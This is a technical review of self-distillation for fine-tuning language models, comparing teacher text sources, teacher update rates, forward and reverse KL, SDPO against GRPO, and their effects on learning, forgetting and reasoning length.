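The student can also pick up phrases that make sense only for the teacher. A teacher with an article in its prompt may begin "Based on the text...", and the student sometimes learns to do the same when its own prompt contains no article. Excluding the first few tokens of each answer from the loss suppressed such phrases without lowering accuracy, although the researchers regard this as a workaround.

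A more basic limitation is that the teacher is the same model as the student, so it can demonstrate only what a prompt can draw out of it. Shenfeld and colleagues had difficulty turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step. Models that already reason at length can present the opposite problem. Thinking Machines warns that the method is likely to work poorly on recent Qwen models of this kind unless developers regenerate the demonstrations for them. In both cases, the teacher's similarity to the student helps protect old behaviour but also limits what the student can learn.

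### A proof that sparse hints prevent overwriting

*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) explains mathematically why an informed teacher might protect old skills. It treats reasoning as a walk through a graph with no loops. Each point is a state of the argument, such as an equation, and states that differ only by routine manipulation form a cluster. Moves within a cluster are easy, and moves between clusters are the insights a problem requires. A task specifies a starting state and a target cluster, and the model succeeds if its walk ends in that cluster. The model has separate weights for the moves out of each state.

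In SFT, the model trains on complete correct paths. In self-distillation, the teacher is given a hint that lists only the moves between clusters. Bayes' rule defines the teacher's probability for each path as the student's probability, reduced if the path leaves a hinted state by a move other than the one in the hint. The teacher and student therefore differ only at the hinted states, so training changes only the weights for moves out of those states, whereas SFT changes the weights at every state along the path, including the routine ones.

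The proof relies on two main assumptions. First, the pretrained model must already handle routine steps well. It must usually reach a state from which a correct insight is possible, visit all such states reasonably often, and give every move between clusters a small but positive probability. Second, related tasks that need an insight at the same state must need the same insight, so they can conflict only over routine moves.

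Under these assumptions, both methods learn a single task. SFT can bring the probability of a correct move as close to 1 as desired at each state on the correct paths. Self-distillation leaves a small error because it never corrects the pretrained model's mistakes in routine steps.

The methods differ once the model is trained on a second task. Uemura and Suzuki prove that, with self-distillation, the guarantee for the first task holds after any amount of later training, and the probability of each correct insight learned for it never falls. With SFT, they prove that the probability of every old path that conflicts with the new task tends to zero if the two tasks' inputs overlap. Suppose the model solves the old task 90% of the time, using ten equally likely paths, four of which conflict with the new task. With enough SFT, its success rate on the old task falls to 54%, the combined probability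 of the other six paths.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Self-distillation changes only the weights for insights, where the second assumption rules out conflicts between related tasks. SFT also trains on different content, since its demonstrations include the routine moves that the hint omits. If SFT trained only on the hinted moves, it would change the weights at the same few states and should avoid forgetting for the same reason. The theorem is therefore mainly about sparse supervision. A real language model has no separate weights for each step of an argument, so a correction at one step can affect others.

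Uemura and Suzuki tested the mechanism on Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained on algebra problems and then on probability problems. Self-distillation preserved performance on algebra, while SFT lost much of it. At steps without hints, the self-distilled model's predictions changed little, while the SFT model's changed a lot. However, the method was more restrained than Shenfeld and colleagues', because it gave a hint only where the student had gone wrong and limited the hint's effect on the teacher to 0.1 nats.

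According to the theory, training on the student's own text also has a weakness. If the pretrained model very rarely enters some part of the graph, training may never reach it. The model can then solve the task reliably from the usual starting point but fail to continue from a partial solution in that part of the graph.

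## Choosing the training text, the teacher's speed and the divergence

The methods of Shenfeld and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues differ both in which model generates the training text and in whether the teacher changes during training, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. To separate the effects of such choices, Zuin and colleagues wrote methods of this kind as a single loss with three open choices and trained models with every combination.

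Take a question x, a reference answer c and a training text y. At each position t in y, both models predict the next token:

teacher: qₜ = π\*(· | x, c, text so far)

student: pₜ = π(· | x, text so far)

The loss is the average distance between qₜ and pₜ over all positions, and training adjusts only the student. The open choices are which model generates y, how closely the teacher's weights follow the student's, and whether the distance is forward or reverse KL.

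Zuin and colleagues tested all 20 combinations of two sources of text, five teacher speeds and two directions of KL. They ran each combination on five tasks with two models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Ministral 3 3B Instruct), three learning rates and two random seeds, which made 1,200 runs. They also ran SFT on the same reference answers at seven learning rates, which added 140 runs.

Three of the tasks build on what the models already do: tool use, chemistry questions, and puzzles that ask for a position on a grid after a series of moves. The other two contradict it. One is the same grid puzzles with the compass rotated a quarter-turn, so that a step north moves one cell east, and the other is arithmetic in base nine, where 7 + 5 = 13. The rules never appear in the prompts, so the student has to learn them from training. Before training, Qwen solved 91.4% of the ordinary arithmetic problems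 but only 13.5% of the base-nine ones.

### Which model writes the text

Zuin and colleagues compared pairs of settings that differed only in the source of the text. The table shows the median gain in new-task accuracy, in points, from using the teacher's text instead of the student's.

| Task | Qwen | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +1.8 | +1.7 |
| Chemistry | −2.9 | +2.0 |
| Grid puzzles | +2.4 | +2.5 |
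| Grid puzzles, rotated compass | +4.9 | +4.4 |
| Base-nine arithmetic | +12.7 | +10.9 |

Across the two contradictory tasks, the median gain was about 8 points for each model. These medians include many settings that worked badly, and the gap between the best settings was sometimes much larger. With forward KL and the best teacher speed for each source, Qwen gained 88 points on the rotated compass when trained on the teacher's text but only 26 when trained on its own.

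A further test suggests why. On 64 grid puzzles, the researchers gave the untrained teacher a partial solution that used the ordinary compass, as a student would write it, and measured the probability the teacher assigned to the correct next move. For Qwen this was 0.48 on the ordinary puzzles but 0.15 on the rotated ones, even though the teacher had the full rotated solution in its prompt. When the teacher continued its own text, the probability on the rotated puzzles was 0.39. The student's earlier moves apparently make the teacher revert to the ordinary compass, which makes its corrections much less useful.

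*Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) reports the same weakness on a task based on Wikipedia, where a teacher reading student-written text makes much the same predictions as the student. Training on the teacher's text was faster, but performance levelled off lower than with the student's text. Starting with the teacher's text and switching to the student's later might help, but Zuin and colleagues tested only one source at a time.

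The source of the text had little effect on retention, and the median difference was at most one point on any task. This need not conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that on-policy data prevents forgetting, because both sources here are versions of the same model and both write new text throughout training. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) also found that forgetting in distillation depended mainly on the learning rate and much less on which model wrote the text.

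### How fast the teacher moves

After each student update, a moving teacher takes a weighted average of its own weights and the student's:

new teacher = (1 − α) · old teacher + α · new student.

At α = 0 the teacher is frozen, and at α = 1 it always equals the student. After n updates, the original model's share of the average is (1 − α)ⁿ, which halves every ln 2 / −ln(1 − α) updates.

| Rate α | Updates for the original's share to halve | Original's share after 100 updates |
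|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 100% |
| 0.02 | 34 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 14 | 0.6% |
| 0.10 | 6.6 | 0.003% |
| 0.25 | 2.4 | practically zero |

A frozen teacher keeps pulling the student toward what the original model would do with the answer in its prompt, however long training lasts. A moving teacher gradually loses this link to the original model, and eventually reflects only recent versions of the student. It can still limit sudden changes, but it does little to prevent slow drift.

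The benefit of a moving teacher is that it can improve along with the student. The next table shows Qwen's accuracy gain with a moving teacher minus its gain with a frozen one. Each figure is the median difference, in points, across both text sources, both directions of KL and all three learning rates.

| Task | α = 0.02 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +2.5 | −2.4 | −18.8 | −51.7 |
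| Chemistry | +4.3 | +6.0 | +6.3 | +6.3 |
| Grid puzzles | +5.8 | +10.4 | +21.9 | +11.9 |
| Grid puzzles, rotated compass | +1.9 | +7.5 | +17.1 | +10.7 |
| Base-nine arithmetic | +3.9 | +9.0 | +18.4 | +21.6 |

The best rate also depends on the other settings. With the teacher's text, forward KL and the highest learning rate, accuracy on every task peaked at a slower rate and fell to or below its untrained level at 0.25. Ministral was more sensitive to the rate. Across all tasks, its median advantage over a frozen teacher was 9.0 points at a rate of 0.05, but at 0.25 it did 11.9 points worse. The extra forgetting was less than half a point for Qwen at every rate, but reached 3.3 points for Ministral at 0.25.

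The base-nine task shows how a moving teacher can help. Even with a base-nine solution in its prompt, the original Qwen model used base nine in only 18% of the calculations that reveal which base it was using. After training with a frozen teacher, the student's share was 7%. It rose to 20% when the teacher moved at a rate of 0.02, and to 89% at 0.05. As the student learns the new rule, the teacher picks it up from the student and writes more examples of it. At 0.25 the share reached 100%, but accuracy was no better than before training.

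The benefit of updating the teacher depends on the extra information it receives. When the teacher received only the final answer, without the worked steps, updating it no longer helped, and at most 3% of the student's calculations were in base nine at any update rate. On chemistry, when the extra information was written feedback on the student's answer, a frozen teacher worked best.

Studies have disagreed about whether a moving teacher beats a frozen one. Zuin and colleagues suggest both results can be right, because the studies tested update rates on different sides of the best rate for their task and model. *PE-OPSD* (2026) found a similar pattern in image generators. A frozen teacher matched a slowly moving one early in training but reached a lower ceiling. A rate of 0.001 worked best, and 0.1 badly damaged image quality.

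### Waiting for the student to improve

Because a moving average also copies the student's mistakes, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, tested whether the teacher should instead stay frozen for a while and then copy the student all at once. They trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions using the student's own answers. The teacher usually had another, successful answer to the same question in its prompt. (Zuin and colleagues list this teacher as having no extra information, but the paper's appendix describes it.)

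When the teacher copied the student after every update, training failed almost immediately. Answers kept getting longer, and the researchers stopped the run after 16 steps. Copying every second step left accuracy at 22.5% after 100 steps, compared with 69.7% for a frozen teacher and 75.5% for copying every 50 steps. But when the researchers extended training to 300 steps, the 50-step schedule collapsed. At step 150, the teacher had copied the student while the student's predictions were unusually uncertain, and by step 189 the student was producing repetitive text and answering nothing correctly. The same schedule collapsed with all three random seeds on both chemistry and biology.

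Guo and colleagues then copied the student into the teacher only when three conditions held. The teacher had to have been frozen for at least 30 steps. The student's recent average reward had to exceed its level at the previous copy by at least 0.05. The longest recent answer had to be no more than 3.2 times the average length, since a few very long answers had preceded an earlier failure. On chemistry, this rule updated the teacher only at steps 45, 85 and 130.

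| Teacher | Best accuracy in 300 steps | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen original model | 73.8 | 72.5 |
| Copies the student every 50 steps | 74.4 | 0 |
| Moving average, α = 0.04 | 79.8 | 71.3 |
| Copies only when all conditions hold | 80.9 | 80.6 |

The moving average reached nearly the same peak as the conditional rule, so the rule helped mainly by preventing the later decline. A developer who tracked accuracy and kept the best checkpoint would have lost only about one point by using the simpler moving average. On biology, physics and tool use, the conditional rule finished 1 to 6 points ahead of the moving average.

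Guo and colleagues conclude that training is stabilised by freezing the teacher completely between updates, rather than by the teacher's age. They argue that a moving-average teacher with α = 0.04 lags the student by (1 − α)/α = 24 updates on average, about the same as a teacher copied from the student every 50 steps, yet the copied teacher did better over 100 steps. However, copying every 20 steps scored only 62.9%, well below the moving average, and each schedule in that comparison had only one run. There is stronger evidence that checking the student's progress helps, since the 300-step run without the reward condition collapsed at step 218.

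These experiments measured accuracy only on the task being trained, so they don't show whether a stable teacher also protects other abilities. *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review from August 2026, listed as an open problem how frozen, moving and conditionally updated teachers compare when given the same extra information. Zuin and colleagues have since compared frozen and moving teachers, but not conditionally updated ones.

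### Forward or reverse KL

As the weather example showed, forward KL pushes harder than reverse KL toward tokens that the student considers unlikely. If q is the teacher's probability for a token and p the student's, forward KL pushes the student's raw score by q − p, as *LEAF-OPD* (2026) derives. The corresponding push under reverse KL is

p · [log(q/p) + KL(student‖teacher)],

which shrinks toward zero with p. Suppose the weather teacher gives "cold" a probability of 0.70 and the student gives it 0.001, splitting the rest two to one between "sunny" and "cloudy". Forward KL pushes "cold" up by 0.70, while reverse KL pushes it up by about 0.008.

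This probably explains why Zhu and colleagues found such a large difference between forward and reverse KL when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the reference text itself. On recent news, which the model could not have known, forward KL reached 38% accuracy and reverse KL 11%. On tool use, where the model already had some skill, forward KL scored 66.3% and reverse KL 55.7%.

Zuin and colleagues trained on text from the model itself, which contains fewer surprises of this kind. Switching between forward and reverse KL affected new-task accuracy less than changing the training text or the teacher's speed. Forward KL was ahead by a median of 0.8 points for Qwen and 0.4 for Ministral. When the student and teacher already agree closely, the two directions give nearly the same gradient, so the choice matters little.

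Compared with reverse KL, forward KL lowered Qwen's retention by a median of 0.5 points and raised Ministral's by 0.2. Both differences grew with the learning rate, reaching 1.0 points for Qwen and 1.1 for Ministral at the highest rate.

A developer would therefore do better to tune the teacher's speed and the divergence in a different order for each model. For Qwen on base-nine arithmetic, switching from a frozen teacher to the best teacher speed under reverse KL raised accuracy by 42.0 points and lowered retention by 0.6. Keeping the teacher frozen and switching to forward KL raised accuracy by only 5.8 points and lowered retention by 1.9. For Ministral, switching to forward KL did not lower retention. With the teacher's speed tuned for each direction, forward KL gained 11.5 points more than reverse KL on the same task and retained as much.

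In a smaller test on a third model, Gemma-4-12B, forward KL lowered retention by more than 15 points on base-nine arithmetic. This model's retention varied much more between random seeds, typically by 5 points, but the drop appeared with both seeds. The Gemma teacher also kept generating objections to the base-nine solutions in its prompt until the researchers added an instruction not to correct them.

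The difference between Qwen and Ministral may come from how certain their teachers were. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how widely a model spreads its probability. It is 0.90 nats for the original weather model and 0.39 for the more confident holiday-brochure model. Early in training, the average entropy of the teacher's predictions was 0.31 nats for Qwen and 2.08 for Ministral. This comparison is rough because the two models divide text into different tokens.

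### How the direction changes the student's certainty

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, proved that forward KL leaves a student less certain than its teacher unless it matches the teacher exactly. Let z be the student's raw scores, which a softmax turns into probabilities p. At an optimum, multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above or below 1 cannot reduce the loss. This requires Σ q z and Σ p z to be equal on average over the training text. The student's cross-entropy with the teacher, −Σ q log p, then equals the student's own entropy, which gives

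entropy(student) = entropy(teacher) + KL(teacher‖student).

Reverse KL has no such guarantee and usually lowers entropy. Zucchet and Linderman also trained a small Qwen student with larger Qwen teachers, varying the direction of KL and the source of the text separately. The direction affected entropy two to three times as much as the source of the text did. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, so the loss of variety often seen in on-policy distillation comes from reverse KL.

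Self-distillation can amplify this loss. An informed teacher is usually more certain than the student because it has the answer. If reverse KL makes the student even more certain, a moving teacher becomes more certain too, which further increases the student's certainty. When Zucchet and Linderman trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on chemistry, entropy collapsed under reverse KL, and also when the teacher was always identical to the student. A moving-average teacher with a rate of 0.05 prevented the collapse about as well as a frozen one. Accuracy differed by only a few points among the settings where entropy did not collapse. They ran each setting only once.

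Reverse KL does not always cause this failure. In Zuin and colleagues' experiments, Qwen's best chemistry run with reverse KL and its own text gained 36 points and lost only 0.1 points of retention. Entropy can also rise, as it did from 0.7 to 3.0 nats in Guo and colleagues' long run with a moving average. A sustained change in either direction is worth investigating.

Lower entropy can also make later training harder. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), a small student learned on its own text from a larger, fixed teacher and then trained further with GRPO. During GRPO, the student distilled with reverse KL fell from about 45% to about 36% on a mathematics test, while the one distilled with forward KL rose from about 40% to about 45%. The reverse-KL student was more certain, so RL probably had less varied answers to learn from.

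### Why reverse KL looks safer in theory

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* proves that, in a simple model, SFT on new data alone drives an old behaviour's share to zero. It also analyses reverse KL, where the loss is KL(model‖target) and the target is a mixture in which the old behaviour has share α. Here α is the desired share, not the teacher's speed. Minimising this loss preserves exactly that share.

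Training can also distort the old behaviour without removing it. If we model the old and new behaviours as bell curves whose centres are δ standard deviations apart, the push on a correct old curve shrinks roughly as e^(−δ²/8). This factor is 0.14 when δ is 4 and 0.0003 when δ is 8, so training on very different new behaviour should disturb the old behaviour little.

However, the comparison with SFT changes the target as well as the direction of the KL divergence. Only the reverse-KL target includes the old behaviour. Forward KL toward the same mixture would also have its minimum at share α. The paper's replay result confirms this, since the best model gives the old behaviour a share of exactly 10% when old examples make up 10% of the SFT data. The theorem therefore mainly shows the value of a target that contains the old behaviour.

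Replay has a different use with reverse KL, where the model trains on its own samples and a behaviour that has become rare may be missing from a batch. If 1% of samples show the old behaviour, a batch of 32 misses it 72% of the time. Drawing 5% of the samples from old text reduces this to 14%, and reweighting the samples keeps the average gradient unchanged.

The paper also models Shenfeld and colleagues' method as a teacher that follows the student while a fixed demonstration pulls the teacher toward a set mixture of old and new behaviour. If the pull is stronger than zero and training starts close enough to that mixture, the student converges to it and keeps its share of the old behaviour. The guarantee does not hold without the pull. The theorem assumes the pull is permanent, but in the real method the demonstration is text in the prompt, and its effect depends on the teacher's changing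 weights, so the pull may not last.

### A small model of the trade-offs

Zuin and colleagues built their own simplified model to find out what could produce the trends in their experiments. It generates four-token answers from a vocabulary of eight tokens. Each of the 585 possible partial answers, including the empty one, has a fixed random vector, and a single trainable matrix turns these vectors into next-token probabilities. The old and new tasks share the matrix, so learning one can disturb the other.

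The researchers varied how strongly the initial model prefers its existing answers, how much the extra information helps the teacher, and how similar the old and new inputs are. Over most of the range, a stronger initial preference, which stands in for a contradictory task, increased the advantage of the teacher's text. But the largest gain in their reverse-KL test was only about 1.2 points, so their model does not explain the full effect in language models.

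It also reproduced the rise and fall of the gain on the new task as the teacher's speed increased. With forward KL and the teacher's text, moving from a frozen teacher to a rate of 0.0025 raised the gain from 24.1 to 28.8 points, while forgetting grew from 24.3 to 28.7. At 0.02, the gain fell to 10.5 points and forgetting reached 36.9. The best rate was lower when the extra information helped more at the start. When the researchers corrupted that information heavily, a frozen teacher worked best.

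In the small model, doubling the length of training halved the best rate, at least between 100 and 400 updates, which is a reason not to copy a rate from a run of a different length. At the best rate, about 61% of the teacher's weights still came from the original model when training ended. The language models worked well at much faster rates, at which the original's share halves every 7 to 14 updates, so the small model is a poor guide to which rates to use for them.

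The small model reproduced both patterns for KL direction. Reverse KL retained about 3 points more at intermediate settings, while forward KL learned and retained slightly more when the extra information helped a great deal and the old and new inputs were identical. Zuin and colleagues did not measure how much the extra information helped or how similar the old and new inputs were in the language models, so a developer cannot yet use the small model to choose settings in advance.

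### How the settings compare with SFT

The next table compares the most accurate SFT run with the most accurate self-distillation run for each task. Each cell shows the gain in new-task accuracy followed by the change in retention, both in points.

| Task | Qwen: SFT | Qwen: self-distillation | Ministral: SFT | Ministral: self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +25 / −3.4 | +28 / −2.3 | +62 / −6.0 | +45 / −0.6 |
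| Chemistry | +36 / −5.7 | +36 / −0.1 | +34 / −5.0 | +32 / −3.9 |
| Grid puzzles | +72 / −7.7 | +61 / −1.6 | +79 / −20.6 | +56 / −9.2 |
| Grid puzzles, rotated compass | +97 / −13.1 | +88 / −1.8 | +95 / −13.5 | +76 / −2.8 |
| Base-nine arithmetic | +59 / −7.9 | +51 / −2.8 | +58 / −5.5 | +40 / −4.5 |

SFT learned the most in eight of the ten cases, but its most accurate runs lost 3 to 21 points of retention. Shenfeld and colleagues' claim that self-distillation consistently outperforms SFT therefore holds for the trade-off between learning and retention, but not for new-task accuracy alone.

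Joshi and colleagues' work raises the question of whether gentler SFT would do as well. Zuin and colleagues partly address this by comparing self-distillation with SFT at all seven learning rates. For each combination of task, text source and KL direction, they took the self-distillation run that learned the most and checked whether any SFT run matched or beat it on both measures. No SFT run did in 17 of the 20 cases for Qwen and 14 of the 20 for Ministral.

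For that comparison, the researchers had chosen the self-distillation learning rate partly to limit forgetting. When they chose it for new-task accuracy instead, the count stayed at 17 for Qwen but fell to 11 for Ministral. They also did not vary the batch size, which Joshi and colleagues had lowered along with the learning rate. Self-distillation's advantage over carefully tuned SFT is fairly clear for Qwen but appears in only about half the cases for Ministral.

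## When self-distillation makes forgetting worse

Most of the favourable evidence for self-distillation comes from comparisons with SFT, usually after training on a single task. Self-distillation compares less well with RL. When a model is trained on several tasks in sequence, or relies on long reasoning, it can do more damage than GRPO, an RL method that gives each whole answer a single score. Much of the evidence for this concerns self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which replaces that score with an informed teacher.

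### How SDPO turns feedback into a teacher

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a program fails because of one wrong index, all of its tokens become less likely, including the correct ones. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, designed SDPO to judge each token separately:

1. The student writes a group of answers to a question, and a program checks them.
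2. The teacher receives the question and some help. If any answer in the group was correct, the teacher sees it as a sample solution. Otherwise it sees feedback on the failed attempt, such as an error message.
3. As in Shenfeld and colleagues' method, the teacher scores the student's answer at every position, and the student moves toward the teacher's probabilities.

The advantage of a token is log(teacher/student), so it can be positive at one position and negative at the next. In one example, a student wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n and then received the feedback "Don't include n." The teacher's probabilities differed from the student's mainly on the tokens that set the end of the range.

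The basic loss is reverse KL. In practice, Hübotter and colleagues used a slowly updated teacher and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint.

On 131 competition programming problems, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% when trained with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. On science and tool use, answers from the SDPO model were on average less than a third as long as those from the GRPO model. After the programming run, the model's average on other tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO, so SDPO caused slightly less forgetting, though this was measured after only one task.

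### Four tasks in sequence

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Denser ≠ Better*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which reasons at length before answering, on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. SDPO's teacher received one of the model's own correct solutions, and in the main version the teacher's weights were frozen. The mathematics scores below come from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, and the averages cover ten tests.

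| Trained so far | Maths: GRPO | Maths: SDPO | Tool use: GRPO | Tool use: SDPO | Average: GRPO | Average: SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 | 48.9 | 48.9 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Maths | 44.7 | 56.4 | 50.5 | 52.1 | 64.5 | 64.3 |
| + science | 54.9 | 49.3 | 52.1 | 48.5 | 66.9 | 67.0 |
| + tool use | 56.2 | 41.1 | 58.7 | 37.4 | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| + coding | 57.3 | 34.4 | 57.7 | 9.9 | 69.9 | 52.6 |

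SDPO initially gained twice as much as GRPO on mathematics, and it finished ahead on science, at 70.7% against 61.9%. But it lost nearly all of its mathematics gain during the later stages, while the GRPO model kept improving at mathematics even when training on something else.

The tool-use result involves more than forgetting, because the SDPO model's score fell from 48.5% to 37.4% during the stage that was supposed to teach it tool use. Its score on a second tool-use test fell from 76.7% to 30.8%. When Wang and colleagues used SDPO to train the original model on tool use alone, its score on the first test rose to 55.5%. The earlier stages had apparently left the model unable to learn the task through SDPO.

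The same contrast appeared in Olmo-3-7B-Think. Over the four tasks, GRPO raised its average from 46.0 to 59.9, while SDPO left it at 45.6.

These comparisons do not isolate the training objective, however, because SDPO also used a learning rate of 0.00001, ten times GRPO's, and batches of 32 questions where GRPO used 8. Wang and colleagues took the learning rates from Hübotter and colleagues, who had chosen them for accuracy on the new task. Joshi and colleagues showed how much forgetting choosing a learning rate this way can cause in SFT. Wang and colleagues also found that SDPO changed the model's weights and answers more than GRPO did, but the higher learning rate could by itself produce much of that difference.

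### Teacher speed and collapse

Wang and colleagues also varied the teacher's speed while training the model on one task at a time. The original model averaged 63.1 across the six tests used here.

| Teacher rate | AIME after maths | Average after maths | Average after science | Average after tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 56.4 | 68.6 | 68.4 | 68.2 |
| 0.5% | 57.9 | 68.6 | 68.3 | 65.5 |
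| 1% | 56.0 | 69.1 | 68.5 | 64.8 |
| 2% | 52.7 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 66.1 |
| 5% | 34.4 | 63.7 | 66.9 | 67.2 |

On mathematics, any rate up to 1% worked about equally well, but a rate of 5% removed nearly all of the gain on AIME. On tool use, the frozen teacher did best and the 5% teacher came second, so performance did not rise or fall steadily with the rate. Zuin and colleagues likewise found in a wider sweep that the best rate depends on the task and the model.

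The 5% teacher caused the model to collapse over the sequence of tasks. By the end of the tool-use stage, the model scored close to zero on every test and endlessly repeated the command that draws a box around a final answer. The mathematics and science prompts had asked for boxed answers, but the tool-use prompts required a different format. Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to a feedback loop. The student produces a frequent token too often, the moving teacher comes to favour it too, and the teacher then makes the token still more likely in the student.

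Changing the order of the tasks only partly helped. When the third stage was coding instead of tool use, the model kept much of its general ability but scored below 1% on both tool-use tests. Leaving a random 75% of tokens out of the loss raised the average after three stages from 0.05 to 23.5, still far below the original model's 61.6.

A different update schedule worked better, at least on mathematics. Wang and colleagues froze the teacher for ten steps at a time, then moved it 40% of the way toward the student. They chose 40% because a moving average with a rate of 5% covers about that much of the distance to a fixed student in ten steps (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). AIME accuracy rose from 34.4% to 55.0%, and the average over five tests rose from 65.3 to 71.8. Copying the student completely every ten steps did slightly better, averaging 72.9, while a teacher that stayed frozen throughout averaged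 71.9.

This suggests that constant movement did more harm than the amount of updating. But the runs lasted only 50 steps and covered only mathematics. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a teacher that copied the student on a fixed schedule also performed well early on but collapsed later, so the repair may not last through a long sequence of tasks.

More supervision did not help reliably either. The main version of SDPO left the model's reasoning out of the loss. When Wang and colleagues included it, the score on the second tool-use test rose from 76.0% to 80.6% after tool-use training, but the AIME score fell from 56.4% to 38.1% after mathematics training. They suggest that reasoning about tools is short and follows a fixed form, whereas a long mathematical argument contains many tokens that have little to do with whether the answer is right.

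### Partly similar tasks and merged weights

Forgetting after a single SDPO stage was uneven. Wang and colleagues measured the distance between each training task and each test using numerical representations of their questions. Tests very close to the training task usually improved, as did some of the most distant ones. The losses were concentrated among tests at intermediate distances. After mathematics training with a frozen teacher, for example, the model lost 4.2 points on GPQA's science questions and 7.1 on logic puzzles. Wang and colleagues suggest that such tasks are similar enough for the training to affect them but too different to benefit.

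The evidence for this pattern is weak. GPQA accounts for four of the six intermediate cases listed, and its score fell after SDPO training on each of the four tasks. The drops could be due to something about GPQA rather than its distance from the training data. Logic puzzles give the idea better support, since scores on them fell after mathematics training but rose by 8.2 points after science training, which was further from the puzzles by this measure.

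Some of the damage was reversible. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on mathematics and moved its weights halfway back to the original. In a second version, they split the change to each weight matrix into components, kept the 16 largest, and applied those at half strength.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | Logic puzzles | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.7 | 62.9 | 81.6 | 61.6 |
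| GRPO | 44.7 | 62.8 | 80.8 | 64.5 |
| SDPO | 56.4 | 58.7 | 74.5 | 64.3 |
| SDPO, half the change | 51.7 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 64.0 |
| SDPO, half of the 16 largest components | 50.2 | 61.6 | 79.4 | 64.1 |

Both merged models keep most of the mathematics gain and recover much of what SDPO lost elsewhere. The second beats GRPO by 5.5 points on AIME and trails it by only 1.4 points on logic puzzles. So SDPO had changed the model more than it needed to, and a developer can undo part of that change after training. This experiment covered only mathematics, and merging would probably not restore a model that had already collapsed.

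### Moving further than the task requires

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about how far an informed teacher pulls the student. It starts from the argument in *RL's Razor* that on-policy RL tends to find a nearby solution to the new task. A teacher given a particular solution may not pull the student toward the nearest one.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and two wrong ones, C and D. The original model answers A 40% of the time and B 10% of the time, and we want it to answer correctly 90% of the time. The nearest distribution that achieves this multiplies both correct probabilities by 0.9/0.5 and both wrong ones by 0.1/0.5, so A remains four times as likely as B. A teacher that has seen B as the sample solution might reach the same success rate by dropping A altogether.

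| Distribution | A | B | C | D | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Nearest with 90% success | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.37 nats |
| Teacher shown B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.82 nats |

Both are right equally often, but the teacher is 1.45 nats further from the original. The theorem states that this excess always equals the distance between the teacher's distribution and the nearest one:

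KL(teacher‖original) − KL(nearest‖original) = KL(teacher‖nearest).

Here the right-hand side is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.18), which is 1.45. For an answer with many tokens, it is the sum of the distances at each position, averaged over answers sampled from the teacher. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same at every position that occurs in the teacher's answers. Training on the student's own text therefore does not guarantee a nearby solution, because the teacher still sets the student's target at each position.

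The size of the excess depends on which answers the teacher is shown. The example assumes that it is always shown B. In SDPO, the sample solution is one of the student's own correct answers, so at the start of training the teacher would be shown A four times as often as B. Suppose that a teacher shown A gives (0.9, 0, 0.06, 0.04). Under forward KL, the student minimises its loss by matching the weighted average of the two teachers, which is (0.72, 0.18, 0.06, 0.04). This is exactly the nearest distribution, so the excess disappears. Under the Jensen–Shannon divergence that Wang and colleagues used, the excess would be about 0.07 nats. In this simple case, the theorem therefore predicts little excess drift for SDPO. It predicts more for methods that, like Shenfeld and colleagues', show the teacher one fixed solution to each question.

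Even then, the comparison is with an ideal form of RL, not SFT. Training on B alone until the model always answered B would move it 2.30 nats from the original.

Wang and colleagues assume that, at equal accuracy, a larger KL(original‖tuned) on the new task causes more forgetting. For the teacher shown B, this divergence from the original model is infinite because the teacher gives A no probability. But later tests on language models found a much weaker relation between KL and forgetting than *RL's Razor* did, so the theorem explains how excess drift can arise but doesn't establish how much ability the model will lose.

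### Harm to long reasoning

Self-distillation can also damage the skill it is supposed to teach. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems and found that SDPO steadily shortened the models' answers and worsened their performance on competition problems. They traced the effect to what a model writes when it already has the solution.

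In one experiment, researchers gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 problems that it usually failed, with different amounts of help, and counted its uses of ten words that often mark uncertainty, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

| Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Uncertainty words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
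| Answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A model with the full solution in its prompt has little need to check a step or try another approach. Its answer is correct but leaves out the work that a model without the solution would need to do. To test whether training on such answers does harm, Kim and colleagues ran SFT on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in the prompt. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. It fell only to 51.0% after SFT on 800 correct answers that the model had written without help.

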